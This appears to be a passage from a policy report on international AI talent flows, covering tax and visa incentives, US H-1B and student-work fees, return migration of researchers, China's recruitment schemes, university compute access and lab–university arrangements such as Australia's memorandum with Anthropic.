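The United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax, and BCG reports that it attracted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers in 2025. BCG counts anyone with a bachelor's degree as highly skilled, so most of these workers are probably not in AI. The country is, however, catching up with Britain as a destination for AI workers, although in 2025 Chatham House still considered the Gulf to be at an early stage as a centre for AI talent. The Emirates also offer long residence permits and new data centres, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth is due to tax.

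Salary supplements should affect a university researcher's choice much as tax relief does, and a government can aim them at people in lower-paid posts. But they may cause resentment if a new arrival earns twice as much as existing colleagues.

#### Whole teams

Recruiting a team lets each member keep some colleagues and brings over tacit knowledge that one person would struggle to pass on. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three computer-vision researchers together from Google DeepMind in Zurich and opened an office in the city for them. Meta hired the same three about six months later. The case shows how strongly researchers can insist on staying together, and that an employer who hires a whole team can also lose all of it at once. The move hurt Zurich less than OpenAI, because researchers who change employers within a city still add to its cluster.

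### China's attempt to recruit foreigners

Over two years, China introduced a visa for scientists, offered lucrative grants and made recruitment a national priority, according to an October 2026 New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. Few foreign AI researchers came, and almost all the researchers working in China in the Carnegie sample had earned their first degree there.

The offers can be generous. Egypt Independent lists priority access to research funding, bonuses, housing allowances and family support. China's K visa, which opened on 1 October 2025, is for young science and technology graduates. The Takshashila Institution's *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?* (2025) explains that applicants don't need a Chinese employer to sponsor them and can look for work after they arrive.

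It was less clear whether they could legally take that work. The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* (2025) reported that officials had not published the eligibility rules by the launch date, and that state media spoke of business and educational "exchanges". Many Chinese graduates were struggling to find jobs, and critics online accused the government of inviting foreigners to take them. The Communist Party's newspaper defended the visa but assured readers that it "cannot be equated with immigration". Scientists with families may well have taken this to mean that they should not plan to settle in China.

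Foreign researchers who move to China have poor prospects of staying permanently. China granted fewer than 5,000 permanent residence cards between 2004 and 2014, and EqualOcean describes citizenship as almost entirely closed to foreigners. It adds that most Chinese technology companies work in Chinese. They have little reason to change, because they can hire from the world's largest supply of Chinese-speaking AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment observes that these researchers can now do frontier work at home without operating in a second language, but a foreigner who moves to Hangzhou has to work in one. Chatham House also mentions worries about data privacy, intellectual property and personal freedom.

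China still attracts some foreign researchers. Academics cited in Teng's *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (2026) say Chinese institutions increasingly attract scholars whom Beijing has not targeted, especially those early in their careers. Hong Kong's universities have recruited hundreds of academics, according to Huxiu, and their use of English probably helps. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate, but most of the people it names appear to be of Chinese descent. The German research institute MERICS noted in *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024) that Beijing was also turning to neighbouring and less developed countries. Recruits from these countries may not appear among NeurIPS authors for years.

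The results are a fairer test of China's grants than of the K visa. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers months before the visa existed, whereas China has run generous recruitment schemes for well over a decade. Zwetsloot had already found in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that plans for attracting foreigners looked impressive on paper but had mixed results. The visa could still do better if China clarifies visa holders' right to work and offers a route to permanent residence.

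### American restrictions since 2025

The United States already offers researchers compute, high pay and strong colleagues, but it has made foreigners' position there less secure. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B applications. Under official guidance issued a month later, the fee did not apply to students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, so it mainly affected employers hiring from abroad.

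By late 2026 the rules stood as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Annual H-1B limit | 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees |
| $100,000 fee | Extended to 21 September 2027, but two federal judges have ruled against it |
| New $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Fees for work after or during a degree | Proposed in October 2026: $70,000 at first, $30,000 for each later period |

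The legal fight over the original $100,000 H-1B fee has been confusing for anyone planning a move. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that a judge voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. A court refused to revive it in July, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Trump still extended the order in September, and The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) also reports a separate order for closer scrutiny of employers who hire foreigners. Later that month a second judge ruled against the fee. The replacement proposed in August would cover applications subject to the annual limit, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). Universities are outside that limit,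 so the replacement would probably not apply to them.

The proposed student fee may matter more for AI. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in their field for up to 12 months, and science and technology graduates can add another 24 (*DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, 2026). Many foreign researchers start their American careers this way. The Department of Homeland Security says the fee is meant to fight fraud and protect American workers (*Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026). In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (2026), Shen objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the university would have to pay before it could recommend a student, and might have to pay several times for the same student. Three years of work after a degree would cost at least $100,000. OpenAI could reimburse that for a graduate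 it badly wanted, but a hospital or a young company usually could not, so the fee would push the remaining foreign graduates towards the richest employers.

#### What happens to people who are turned away

Some foreign researchers never move to America in the first place. Huxiu reports that international applications for American doctoral places in 2026–27 fell by 21% and student visas by 23%, while the government froze or ended more than 8,000 research grants. These losses will take years to appear among senior researchers. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) makes the same point about the Carnegie data, which include many people who chose America before the rules changed.

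Some researchers who give up on moving to the United States seem to stay at home. BCG estimates that cross-border moves by AI workers fell by 12% worldwide in 2025, and that the American share of them also fell. If everyone who gave up on the United States had moved to another country, the world total would not have fallen. The fall may have other causes, such as tighter rules in Canada and Britain. The American share rose for highly skilled workers in general and for people with doctorates, so American restrictions had not yet made the country unpopular with all skilled migrants.

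Companies can also hire people without bringing them to America. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School studied earlier limits on H-1B visas in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023). The annual limit fell sharply in 2004, and in some later years a lottery decided which companies got the workers they wanted. She found that for each visa a multinational failed to get, it employed about 0.4 more people at its foreign offices, or about 0.9 more if it was among the most international companies. Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada.

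The additional staff were not necessarily the people whose applications had failed, and the study covers far more than AI. Still, it suggests that a country can benefit from American restrictions if it already has offices of American companies. London, Zurich and Singapore are well placed for this, whereas a country with no such office would have to rely on its own employers. The host also benefits less than it appears to when the work remains under American control. Foreign staff at Anthropic, for example, lost access to Fable 5.

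Some people do go to a third country. In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, Brinatti and Guo (2023) found that skilled immigration to Canada rose after American officials began refusing more H-1B applications in 2017. Canada's quick and fairly predictable points system at the time was probably as important as the refusals. France's 41 recruits from the United States fit the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

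The fees may even help some AI companies. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large outsourcing firms. With fewer of them in the lottery, a frontier lab has a better chance of getting one of the 85,000 visas.

### Stars, engineers and students

The best evidence on what attracts star researchers is for tax relief. Stars are also the group most able to find a way around visa rules. A large grant or a new institute can attract a few of them, as France and Beijing have shown, but compute and colleagues probably matter more to them than another raise on an already high salary. A government that cannot offer good compute and colleagues will have to overpay. Stars are also likely to receive other offers after they arrive.

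There are more engineers, and they usually move for a particular job. A fast, predictable visa helps them move once a good employer wants to hire them, but it doesn't create such employers. Canada's experience in 2023 and Glennon's finding that companies send jobs to wherever they can hire both support this. Tax relief may also attract well-paid engineers, since the Danish scheme was open to high earners in any profession.

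Foreign students move for a good place to study and the right to work afterwards. Kato and Sparber (2013), in *Quotas and Quality*, found that the 2004 cut in H-1B visas discouraged able foreign students in particular from applying to American universities, although the cut affected only what they could do after graduating. Simon (2026) of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a "capture effect" in which the United States attracts good students, draws them into its research networks and keeps many of them for their most productive years. Chatham House notes that AI researchers often stay where they took their degree, so Britain might do the same.

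Students are also the most likely to be stopped by the new restrictions. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singaporean analyst named Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. A country could take advantage of this by offering funded doctoral places now, with a guaranteed work permit at the end. The first students would take four or five years to graduate, which is longer than most ministers stay in office.

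## What returning researchers bring back

Emigrants are often easier to recruit than foreigners. They speak the language, need no visa, and may have parents who want them nearby. The obstacles that keep most foreign AI researchers out of China hardly apply to a Chinese researcher in California. The country's gain from their return depends on what they learned abroad and whether anyone at home can use it.

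### What a returnee can pass on

Researchers who come home from a leading lab bring methods, such as ways to tell early that a training run is going wrong. They also know how thoroughly good labs test a model before release, and can hold their students to that standard. They have contacts abroad who will answer a technical question the same day. Some have learned to manage research, including how to divide a large project among fifty people and when to abandon it.

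Of the things returning researchers bring back, contacts are the easiest to measure. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used publication records to follow people who began their careers in India. Among those who went abroad and later returned, 83% to 87% of co-authors worked outside India around the time of the move abroad, compared with 52% for researchers who never left. The returnees' share fell by 16 to 19 percentage points after they came home, but stayed well above that of researchers who never left. The 52% is surprisingly high, perhaps because some physics papers have hundreds of foreign authors. Returnees may also have been keener to collaborate before they went abroad.

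Much of what returning researchers bring back is useless without the right conditions at home. Someone who has kept training runs going on ten thousand chips can do little with that skill in a department that has sixteen. Returnees also need engineers to work with and colleagues who know enough to follow their advice, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict. Their employers must also let them change things. A young professor who needs a senior one to approve every purchase will soon go back to the old way of working, or leave again. Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, cite research finding that returnees contributed most where institutions and conditions for investment were already sound. Poorer countries have the most to learn from returnees but often lack these conditions.

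People who applied AI abroad need fewer resources when they return than people who developed it. An engineer who spent three years adapting language models to American hospital records could do similar work in Lagos with an open model and a few chips.

### How many come back

Return is hard to measure because it requires observing the same person at home, then abroad, then at home again. Varga and colleagues did this with GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and can state their location on a public profile. They collected ten snapshots of these profiles between 2012 and 2026 and treated the first country in which a person appeared as home. They found 277,502 people who had moved between countries, of whom 13,670 later reappeared at home. Two-thirds of the movers had left in 2024 or later, so they had little time to return. Among those who left in 2016, 2019 or 2021, 8.8%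 were back within five years.

| Country they left | Back within five years |
|---|---|
| Spain | 16.1% |
| France | 15.0% |
| Poland | 14.9% |
| South Korea | 12.5% |
| Canada | 12.4% |
| United Kingdom | 7.6% |
| China | 6.9% |
| India | 4.6% |
| Nigeria | 2.4% |

The true rates are higher, since people often forget to update their profiles. Varga and colleagues cite Amanzadeh, Kermani and McQuade (2024), who found in employment records that 38% of skilled migrants went home within ten years. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the percentages. Poland has a high return rate, while neighbouring Belarus gets back only 3.2%. Varga and colleagues suggest that free movement within the European Union makes it easy to try going home and to leave again if it doesn't work out. A government that wants its emigrants back may therefore do well not to require them to stay once they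 return.

#### Growth at home

Varga and colleagues tested whether people return when their home country catches up economically. For each migrant, they calculated how much the logarithm of the ratio of income per head at home to income per head in the destination had risen since the migrant left. They then compared people who had left the same country for the same destination in different years, so that distance, language and culture could not explain the result.

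A rise of *x* in this measure multiplied the odds of returning in a given period by about e^(0.315*x*). India's income rose relative to America's by about 0.35 on this scale between 2015 and 2025, which implies that people returned at a rate about a tenth higher. Without the comparison within routes, a rise in the measure is associated with lower odds of returning, because countries such as India grow fast but get few people back.

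The researchers conclude that economic growth does more to bring people home than return schemes do, but they did not measure the effect of any scheme, and their estimate for growth is modest. If India grows as the International Monetary Fund forecasts, its annual rate of return would rise by 12% by 2035, from about 1.2% to 1.34%. The data include roughly 33,000 Indian developers abroad, so some 400 now return each year, and the forecast growth would add fewer than fifty. The estimate is also somewhat fragile. The effect almost vanished when the researchers kept only people whose most likely nationality, judging by their name, matched their supposed home country, although this left less than a quarter of the observations.

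For AI researchers, average income may matter less than whether anyone in their home country can offer them chips and interesting work. Family matters too. Varga and colleagues cite a study by Gibson and McKenzie in which high achievers from Pacific countries considered family and way of life as well as income.

#### Indian researchers

Siraj and colleagues found a higher rate of return than the 4.6% in the GitHub data. Of 97,308 researchers who started their careers in India, 27,045 moved abroad and 7,314 of those came back, or 27%. The rate is higher partly because the study follows whole careers, while the GitHub figure stops after five years. The 27% is a lower bound, because some people will return after their last recorded paper. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than ten publications, and it does not count emigrants who came home to work at a company and stopped publishing.

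About 27% of the researchers who left India came back, whether they had first gone to the United States, the European Union or another rich country. They typically left seven years after their first paper and returned 12 to 14 years into their careers. A returnee is therefore usually an experienced researcher who could lead a research group immediately, if the university has one to offer. Many of those who left came from India's best institutions, including the Indian Institutes of Technology, so the 73% with no recorded return probably include a large share of the country's strongest scientists.

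### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek's success has prompted an argument over whether a large country needs returnees at all. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace where the researchers named on the company's first five papers had studied and worked. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, published Zegart and Johnston's follow-up with Stanford HAI, which covers two more DeepSeek papers, including the one on its V4 model.

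| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart see two problems for the United States: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never needed American training.

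The citations and the list of 31 people who worked on all seven papers support the view that returnees are essential. Only ten of the 31 had careers entirely at Chinese institutions, when the overall rate would predict about 17, though some of the other 21 may have no recorded affiliations. The case that a domestic supply is enough is that 145 people is a large research team, and that they helped build models good enough to alarm American companies. Both views could be right, because many people who never left China will have learned from professors who did. The study does not trace who taught whom.

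Very few countries can rely mainly on researchers who have never left. China can because it has an enormous number of graduates and already keeps most of the AI researchers it educates. A country of ten million people would struggle to find 145 such researchers among those who had never left, and would have to rely much more on its emigrants.

#### Problems with the data

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so a sample of its authors leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and stayed. The 70.3% figure therefore doesn't show how many Chinese researchers return. If anything, it is surprisingly low for the staff of a company based in Hangzhou.

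Mistaken identity could explain this. Many Chinese researchers share the same name when it is written in Latin letters, and catalogues sometimes merge their records. The 2025 edition lists Boston Children's Hospital among the authors' current employers. It also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among people who had moved back and forth between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China. A merged profile gains both foreign affiliations and extra citations, so such errors may account for some of the apparent distinction of the 80 researchers with American experience. Their citation counts also rose because many people cited DeepSeek's own papers in 2025.

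The Hoover Institution update also states that the length of a researcher's stay in America did not predict whether they returned. This finding depends on the 13 people who stayed for five years or more, most of whom went back. The first edition had nine such people, only three of whom were still at American institutions. With a sample of nine, the true departure rate could be anywhere between about 30% and 93%, and a sample of 13 doesn't narrow that range much. In the far larger GitHub data, the odds of going home fell by about 11% with each further year abroad. Part of that fall will be because people who had always meant to go home left early. Still, a government would be unwise to assume that emigrants will be as easy to bring back in ten years as in two.

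### China's Young Thousand Talents

Many governments pay researchers to come home. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists such policies in countries including India, Brazil and Australia. The best evidence is on China's Young Thousand Talents scheme, which offered scientists under 40 with research experience abroad a 500,000 yuan bonus (about $75,000) and the chance to apply for a research subsidy of one to three million yuan. In practice it was a scheme for returnees, since very few non-Chinese researchers took part, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

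*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared 399 scientists who accepted an offer between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who turned one down. The figures below come from a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
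|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank among early-career scientists in the US with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The scheme attracted very good scientists, but most of them did not yet have their own laboratory. The offer gave them independence, whereas an assistant professor with a grant would have had to start again.

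The researchers matched the returnees with similar scientists who had stayed abroad. After returning, the returnees published 27% more papers than those scientists. They published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, a position that in most sciences goes to the head of the laboratory. After the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, that ratio fell to 1.4, so these two factors account for roughly 70% of the extra last-author papers. The gains were larger in chemistry and the life sciences, where laboratories need expensive equipment and large teams.

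So the returnees did well largely because China gave them the means to run a research group while they were still young. China might have produced many of the same papers by funding young scientists who had never left. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) also reports that funded returnees outperformed comparable researchers, and recommends more support for young scientists outside the scheme, which had reached only about 4,000 people.

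That paper also reports that scientists who moved to smaller teams after coming to China tended to become more productive. This need not contradict Shi and colleagues. A postdoctoral researcher who leaves a laboratory of forty people to run a group of twelve has moved to a smaller team, but has more help than a former colleague who still works for someone else.

A second evaluation, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable. It found that the recruits' output fell for three years while they moved and set up their laboratories, then rose to about 13.5% above that of similar scientists in years four to six, which only made up for the earlier loss. The two studies' results may differ because Shi and colleagues compared recruits with people who stayed abroad, whereas Ash and colleagues seem to have compared them with anyone who met the criteria, including people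 who had returned to China without the award. If so, returning to China may have helped recruits more than the award did.

The three-year dip should worry anyone planning a similar scheme for AI. If a returnee from a frontier lab spends three years applying for chips and hiring staff, their knowledge will be out of date by the time the group is running, whereas a chemist could still use most of what they knew after the same delay. The award would also look small to someone from a frontier lab, because OpenAI's largest retention bonuses have been about twenty times the Chinese signing bonus.

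### Effects on colleagues and employers

A returnee's own papers are only part of the benefit to the country. Ash and colleagues also found that, over the long run, existing staff in departments that received a recruit each published about 0.6 more papers than similar scientists elsewhere, mostly in good journals below the top tenth. The departments showed no increase in grant-funded papers, and the effect came from recruits who had taken their doctorate abroad, which suggests that colleagues gained knowledge and not just money. Nearly two-fifths of the recruits had taken their doctorate in China and gone abroad only afterwards.

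The result is shaky, though it would be excellent news for return schemes if it held up. In a December 2021 draft, Draca, Ash and colleagues had found the reverse. Existing staff produced about 2% less after a recruit arrived, while the recruits themselves did much better. The later estimate is also very large. The median department in the study had 188 scientists, so 0.6 of a paper each would come to more than a hundred papers. A handful of newcomers is unlikely to have caused all of that. Some departments were probably growing stronger and attracting recruits at the same time.

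Newcomers can also help indirectly. Jia and Fleisher (2020), in *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars*, found that the scheme considerably raised the quality of new staff at China's top mathematics departments. Most of the improvement was at nine elite universities, where the share of recruits with doctorates from the world's top 50 overseas departments rose nearly fourfold. Ash and colleagues mention a similar pattern in evolutionary biology, where hiring a star did not make existing colleagues more productive but did improve the quality of later recruits. A return scheme may therefore widen the gap between a country's best universities and the rest, which is a reasonable trade-off for a country that wants one strong AI centre but not for one trying to get expertise into provincial hospitals.

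The evidence from outside China is more encouraging, as is the evidence on companies, though none of it concerns AI. Fry (2023) found that African scientists who came home raised the output of colleagues who had never left, according to Varga and colleagues' review. Choudhury (2016) found that returnee managers in multinationals increased patenting by local staff, and Giannetti and colleagues (2015) found that returnee directors raised the value of Chinese firms. A manager may spread foreign know-how further than a scientist because dozens of people have to work the manager's way. A returnee who runs a bank's data team could well matter more for AI deployment than one who writes papers.

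### Whether the country they leave loses

American politicians often complain that the country trains other nations' scientists. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, tested this by tracking people who earned a science or engineering doctorate at an American university between 1980 and 2019. They linked each thesis to its author's later papers and used the addresses on those papers to see where the author worked. About 10% had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15. Among those whose theses related to AI, between 20% and 30% left within 15 years.

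More than half of these graduates were American and had less reason to leave, so the overall figure of a quarter probably understates how often foreign graduates left. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates left within 15 years. The study also covers only people who kept publishing, so it largely misses graduates who joined a company and stopped publishing.

The researchers who left America were slightly less successful on average than those who stayed. In their first five years, the stayers published 2.5% more papers, and their papers were more likely to lead directly to a patent. This fits the Chinese evidence that scientists with good positions abroad tend to turn down offers to return. But being in America may itself have made the stayers more productive.

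Shvadron and colleagues then examined who uses the leavers' research by looking at patents, which cite the scientific papers behind an invention. American patent owners made about 70% of the patent citations to work the leavers published while still in the United States. For work published after they left, the American share fell to 50%, while the share from patent owners in the country they moved to rose from 2% to 10%.

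The researchers take this as a sign that America benefits from its graduates even after they leave, and it does. But American patent owners also account for about half of the citations to foreign science in general, and they use the work of a graduate who has moved to Seoul about as much as that of a Korean who never left. The benefit seems to come from the size and skill of American industry, with little added by having trained the scientist.

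In the same figures, the home country's companies and universities account for only a tenth of the patents that build on the returnee's new work, while American ones account for five times as many. A government can pay for the laboratory and the salary and still see most of the inventions appear elsewhere, unless the country has firms that can use the research. Patent counts leave out some of the gain, though, because an engineer who leaves OpenAI for a lab in Paris also brings knowledge that patent citations don't record.

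A country also keeps some contact with researchers who stay abroad. Siraj and colleagues report that between 11% and 17% of the co-authors of Indian researchers who settled abroad were in India. They also describe research by Agrawal and colleagues on Indian inventors, who lost local contacts when colleagues emigrated but could draw on what those emigrants knew. On balance, emigration reduced access to knowledge in India, although links with emigrants were especially valuable for the country's most highly cited inventions. Emigrants can therefore be useful without returning, but they are not a full substitute for people at home.

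How many foreign researchers stay in America depends partly on American law. Shvadron and colleagues cite earlier research in which immigration policy had a large effect. Varga and colleagues found no such effect when they compared destinations by how well their laws integrate immigrants, but those laws cover matters such as family reunification and have little bearing on whether a graduate can get a work visa. The American fees proposed in 2026 would be a much harsher test of whether policy affects who stays, and could send home more Indian engineers than a decade of growth in India.

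### The proposal to "call home" leading researchers

The most ambitious plan for using emigrants is in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The memo was published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include several of the initiative's researchers and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. It proposes that middle-sized powers build frontier models together, because none could afford to do so alone. To staff the project, these countries would "call home" leading researchers from abroad with high pay, large amounts of compute and the chance to work on responsible AI under democratic control.

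The memo's main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, a country other than the United States or China. According to a note, the 100 are the most cited people who label themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar. Because meeting either condition was enough, the 87 include people who already work outside both countries and do not need to be brought back, such as Bengio himself, who works in Montreal. The memo does not give the useful number, which is how many work in the United States and come from a country likely to join. Citations also favour senior academics over the engineers who train current models.

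Evidence on return migration gives little reason to expect that most of these people would move. Even on the more generous estimate, fewer than two in five skilled migrants go home within ten years, and they become less likely to return as they settle. The scientists who turned down the Chinese scheme were those with the best positions abroad, and nearly everyone on a list of the most cited researchers holds a position like that. The new project would offer them far more than China did, however, and could let many of them move together, so that nobody would have to leave a strong group for a place without one.

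The promise of compute is harder to keep. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster behind it more than $20 billion. Governments will be reluctant to spend that much before they know who is coming, but researchers will be reluctant to sign up until the chips exist. Conditional contracts could help, with each researcher agreeing to come only if the computers were ready by a certain date and a certain number of others had signed. This would cost very little to try, and if too few researchers signed, the governments would save a great deal of money by not building the cluster.

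Recruiting less prominent people would probably work better. The Chinese scheme worked best for capable people who did not yet run their own group, and a frontier lab employs many such people. A 32-year-old engineer who has worked on several large training runs but leads nobody might come home to lead a team of ten. If Hugging Face is right about how few people a large training run needs, a few dozen such engineers would be more useful to the project than most of the hundred famous researchers.

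## What universities gain and lose from frontier labs

A government that wants to train AI researchers at home, rather than bring back those who trained abroad, will look first to its universities, but few of them have the equipment. Industry makes about nine in ten notable AI models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers that helps explain why universities make so few. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

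Four chips would need about eight years to train even a small model like Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The gap is also widening, because the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would grow almost 800-fold during a four-year doctorate. Students can still learn a lot on four chips by training tiny models, studying how open ones work and inventing methods that a company later uses on a large scale. But they cannot learn to keep hundreds of chips working for a month, which is a large part of the tacit knowledge that most countries lack.

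### What public computing schemes have changed

The main American remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the government gives researchers computing time and other tools. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. An older programme called ACCESS provides time on shared research computers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Allen and Taufer point out that most of this computing time still goes to strong universities. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of these national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ most of the researchers, so the split may be fair, but it does little to help a college that is trying to start AI research.

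The current funding for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent NAIRR, and the centre is still working out how it will operate. Even if the centre spent the whole sum renting chips at $2.50 an hour each, it could pay for only about fifty training runs the size of SmolLM3's. By late 2026, public computing had made it easier for American professors to try out ideas, but universities were still far from being able to train a frontier model.

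Switzerland put more of its effort into one project. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, describe how two Swiss technical universities worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a language model with open code, weights and training data. Its makers were not trying to compete with the frontier labs. They wanted a model that handled local languages and that Swiss companies and public offices could trust. By building it, they gained direct experience of a large training run without needing anyone's permission. A scheme that divides its chips among 900 teams helps far more researchers but gives none of them that experience.

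### Eight ways to work with a lab

A university that cannot get enough chips may turn to the labs for help. The table lists the usual terms of each arrangement, from the furthest from frontier work to the closest. Individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | What a student learns | Who normally owns the results | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot licences | How to use a finished product and check its answers | The student or university | Allowed |
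| Credits | How to build and test a system around a finished model | The university or researcher | Allowed |
| Sponsored project | Which problems a company cares about, sometimes with its data | Depends on the contract; the company often has first call on a licence | Usually allowed once the company has checked the draft |
| Fellowship | How experienced lab researchers choose and test ideas | Depends on the contract | Often the purpose of the fellowship |
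| Internship | How a team inside the lab works, including its failed experiments | The company | Only with the company's consent |
| Joint doctorate | Much the same as an intern, but over several years and with academic training | Depends on the contract | Required for the thesis, though the company may delay or cut parts |
| Shared appointment | Whatever the professor is free to pass on from the lab | The employer that paid for the work, which can be hard to establish | Allowed for university work; lab work needs consent |
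| Access to unreleased models or their internals | How to find faults that the lab has missed | The lab owns the model; the tester usually owns the findings | Subject to the lab's security checks |

The arrangements that bring universities closest to the labs reach the fewest people. A university can buy a chatbot licence for every student, and a student of law or nursing may need nothing more. Students learn more from credits for using a lab's models, because they have to design something, test it and find out why it fails. However, the labs' standard terms generally forbid customers to train a competing model on a model's output, so a university cannot use free credits as a shortcut to building a national model.

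A sponsored project can pay for people as well as computing, but the company will steer it towards questions that interest the company. Fellows and interns both work with lab staff, usually for a few months, which is a short time to build absorptive capacity. A fellow often works outside the lab's private systems and can publish freely. An intern sees more but has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and so may have little to tell a university supervisor.

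Joint doctorates last long enough for students to form ties to the city where they work. In France, the state subsidises companies that employ doctoral students, whom the company and a university supervise together. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix both did their doctoral research at Meta's Paris lab while enrolled at French universities, and later founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch. One company is weak evidence, but a student who spends three years in a lab and has a supervisor, friends and a flat in the same city is a good candidate to start a company there.

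Academics rarely get access to unreleased models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, with £360 million of public money, was the only government body outside America that could test an early Mythos model for safety. A university group that wants the same access will probably have to work with such an institute.

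#### Where the students go afterwards

Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) shows that 65.7% of new AI doctoral graduates in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44.4% in 2010. The share who went into academia fell from 42.1% to 23.7%. Among the foreign graduates, 81.8% stayed in the United States and 8.6% took jobs elsewhere. These figures predate ChatGPT, and competition for such graduates has grown since.

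Evidence on interns and fellows is mostly anecdotal. People remember Yin Qi's internship at Microsoft Research Asia because he later co-founded Megvii, but interns who went back to ordinary jobs get little coverage. Labs also use internships to choose future staff, so when a country sends its best students to intern in California, those who do well will probably be offered jobs there.

A fair test would follow both the interns and the applicants who narrowly missed a place. A government that pays for placements could ask the labs for both groups' names, with the applicants' consent, and look up where they worked two and five years later.

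### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

On 1 April 2026 Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Five clauses of the published text concern research or skills (Australian Government, 2026).

Clause 2.1 of the memorandum covers technical exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. These exchanges would benefit officials more than students. Anthropic went further in its announcement, promising to share findings about its models' abilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations. The company compared this to its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, and mentioned early access to models there, but the memorandum does not provide for early access.

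In clause 2.2, Anthropic agrees to "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with Australian universities, including on AI safety. The clause names no university and sets no number of projects, and Anthropic could satisfy it by holding a few meetings.

Clause 5.1 supports start-ups, research, education and training, including for small and medium-sized firms. It doesn't specify who will provide the support, though the work "could include" the National AI Centre and the Future Skills Organisation, two Australian bodies that already do similar work.

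Clause 5.2 could be the most valuable to researchers. In it, Anthropic "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits" for them and for local industry through access to its infrastructure. If this means time on Anthropic's chips, Australian students could get practice that few universities can offer. But it could also mean ordinary access to Claude over the internet, which anyone can buy. The clause also contains the firmest promise of the five, that Anthropic will "promote and support skills development for workers", but it sets no deadline or number of workers.

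Under clause 5.3, the two sides will look for ways to build civil servants' skills and to use AI in priority areas. This could help with the shortage of officials who can buy AI well, although it is questionable for a supplier to train the people who will judge its bids.

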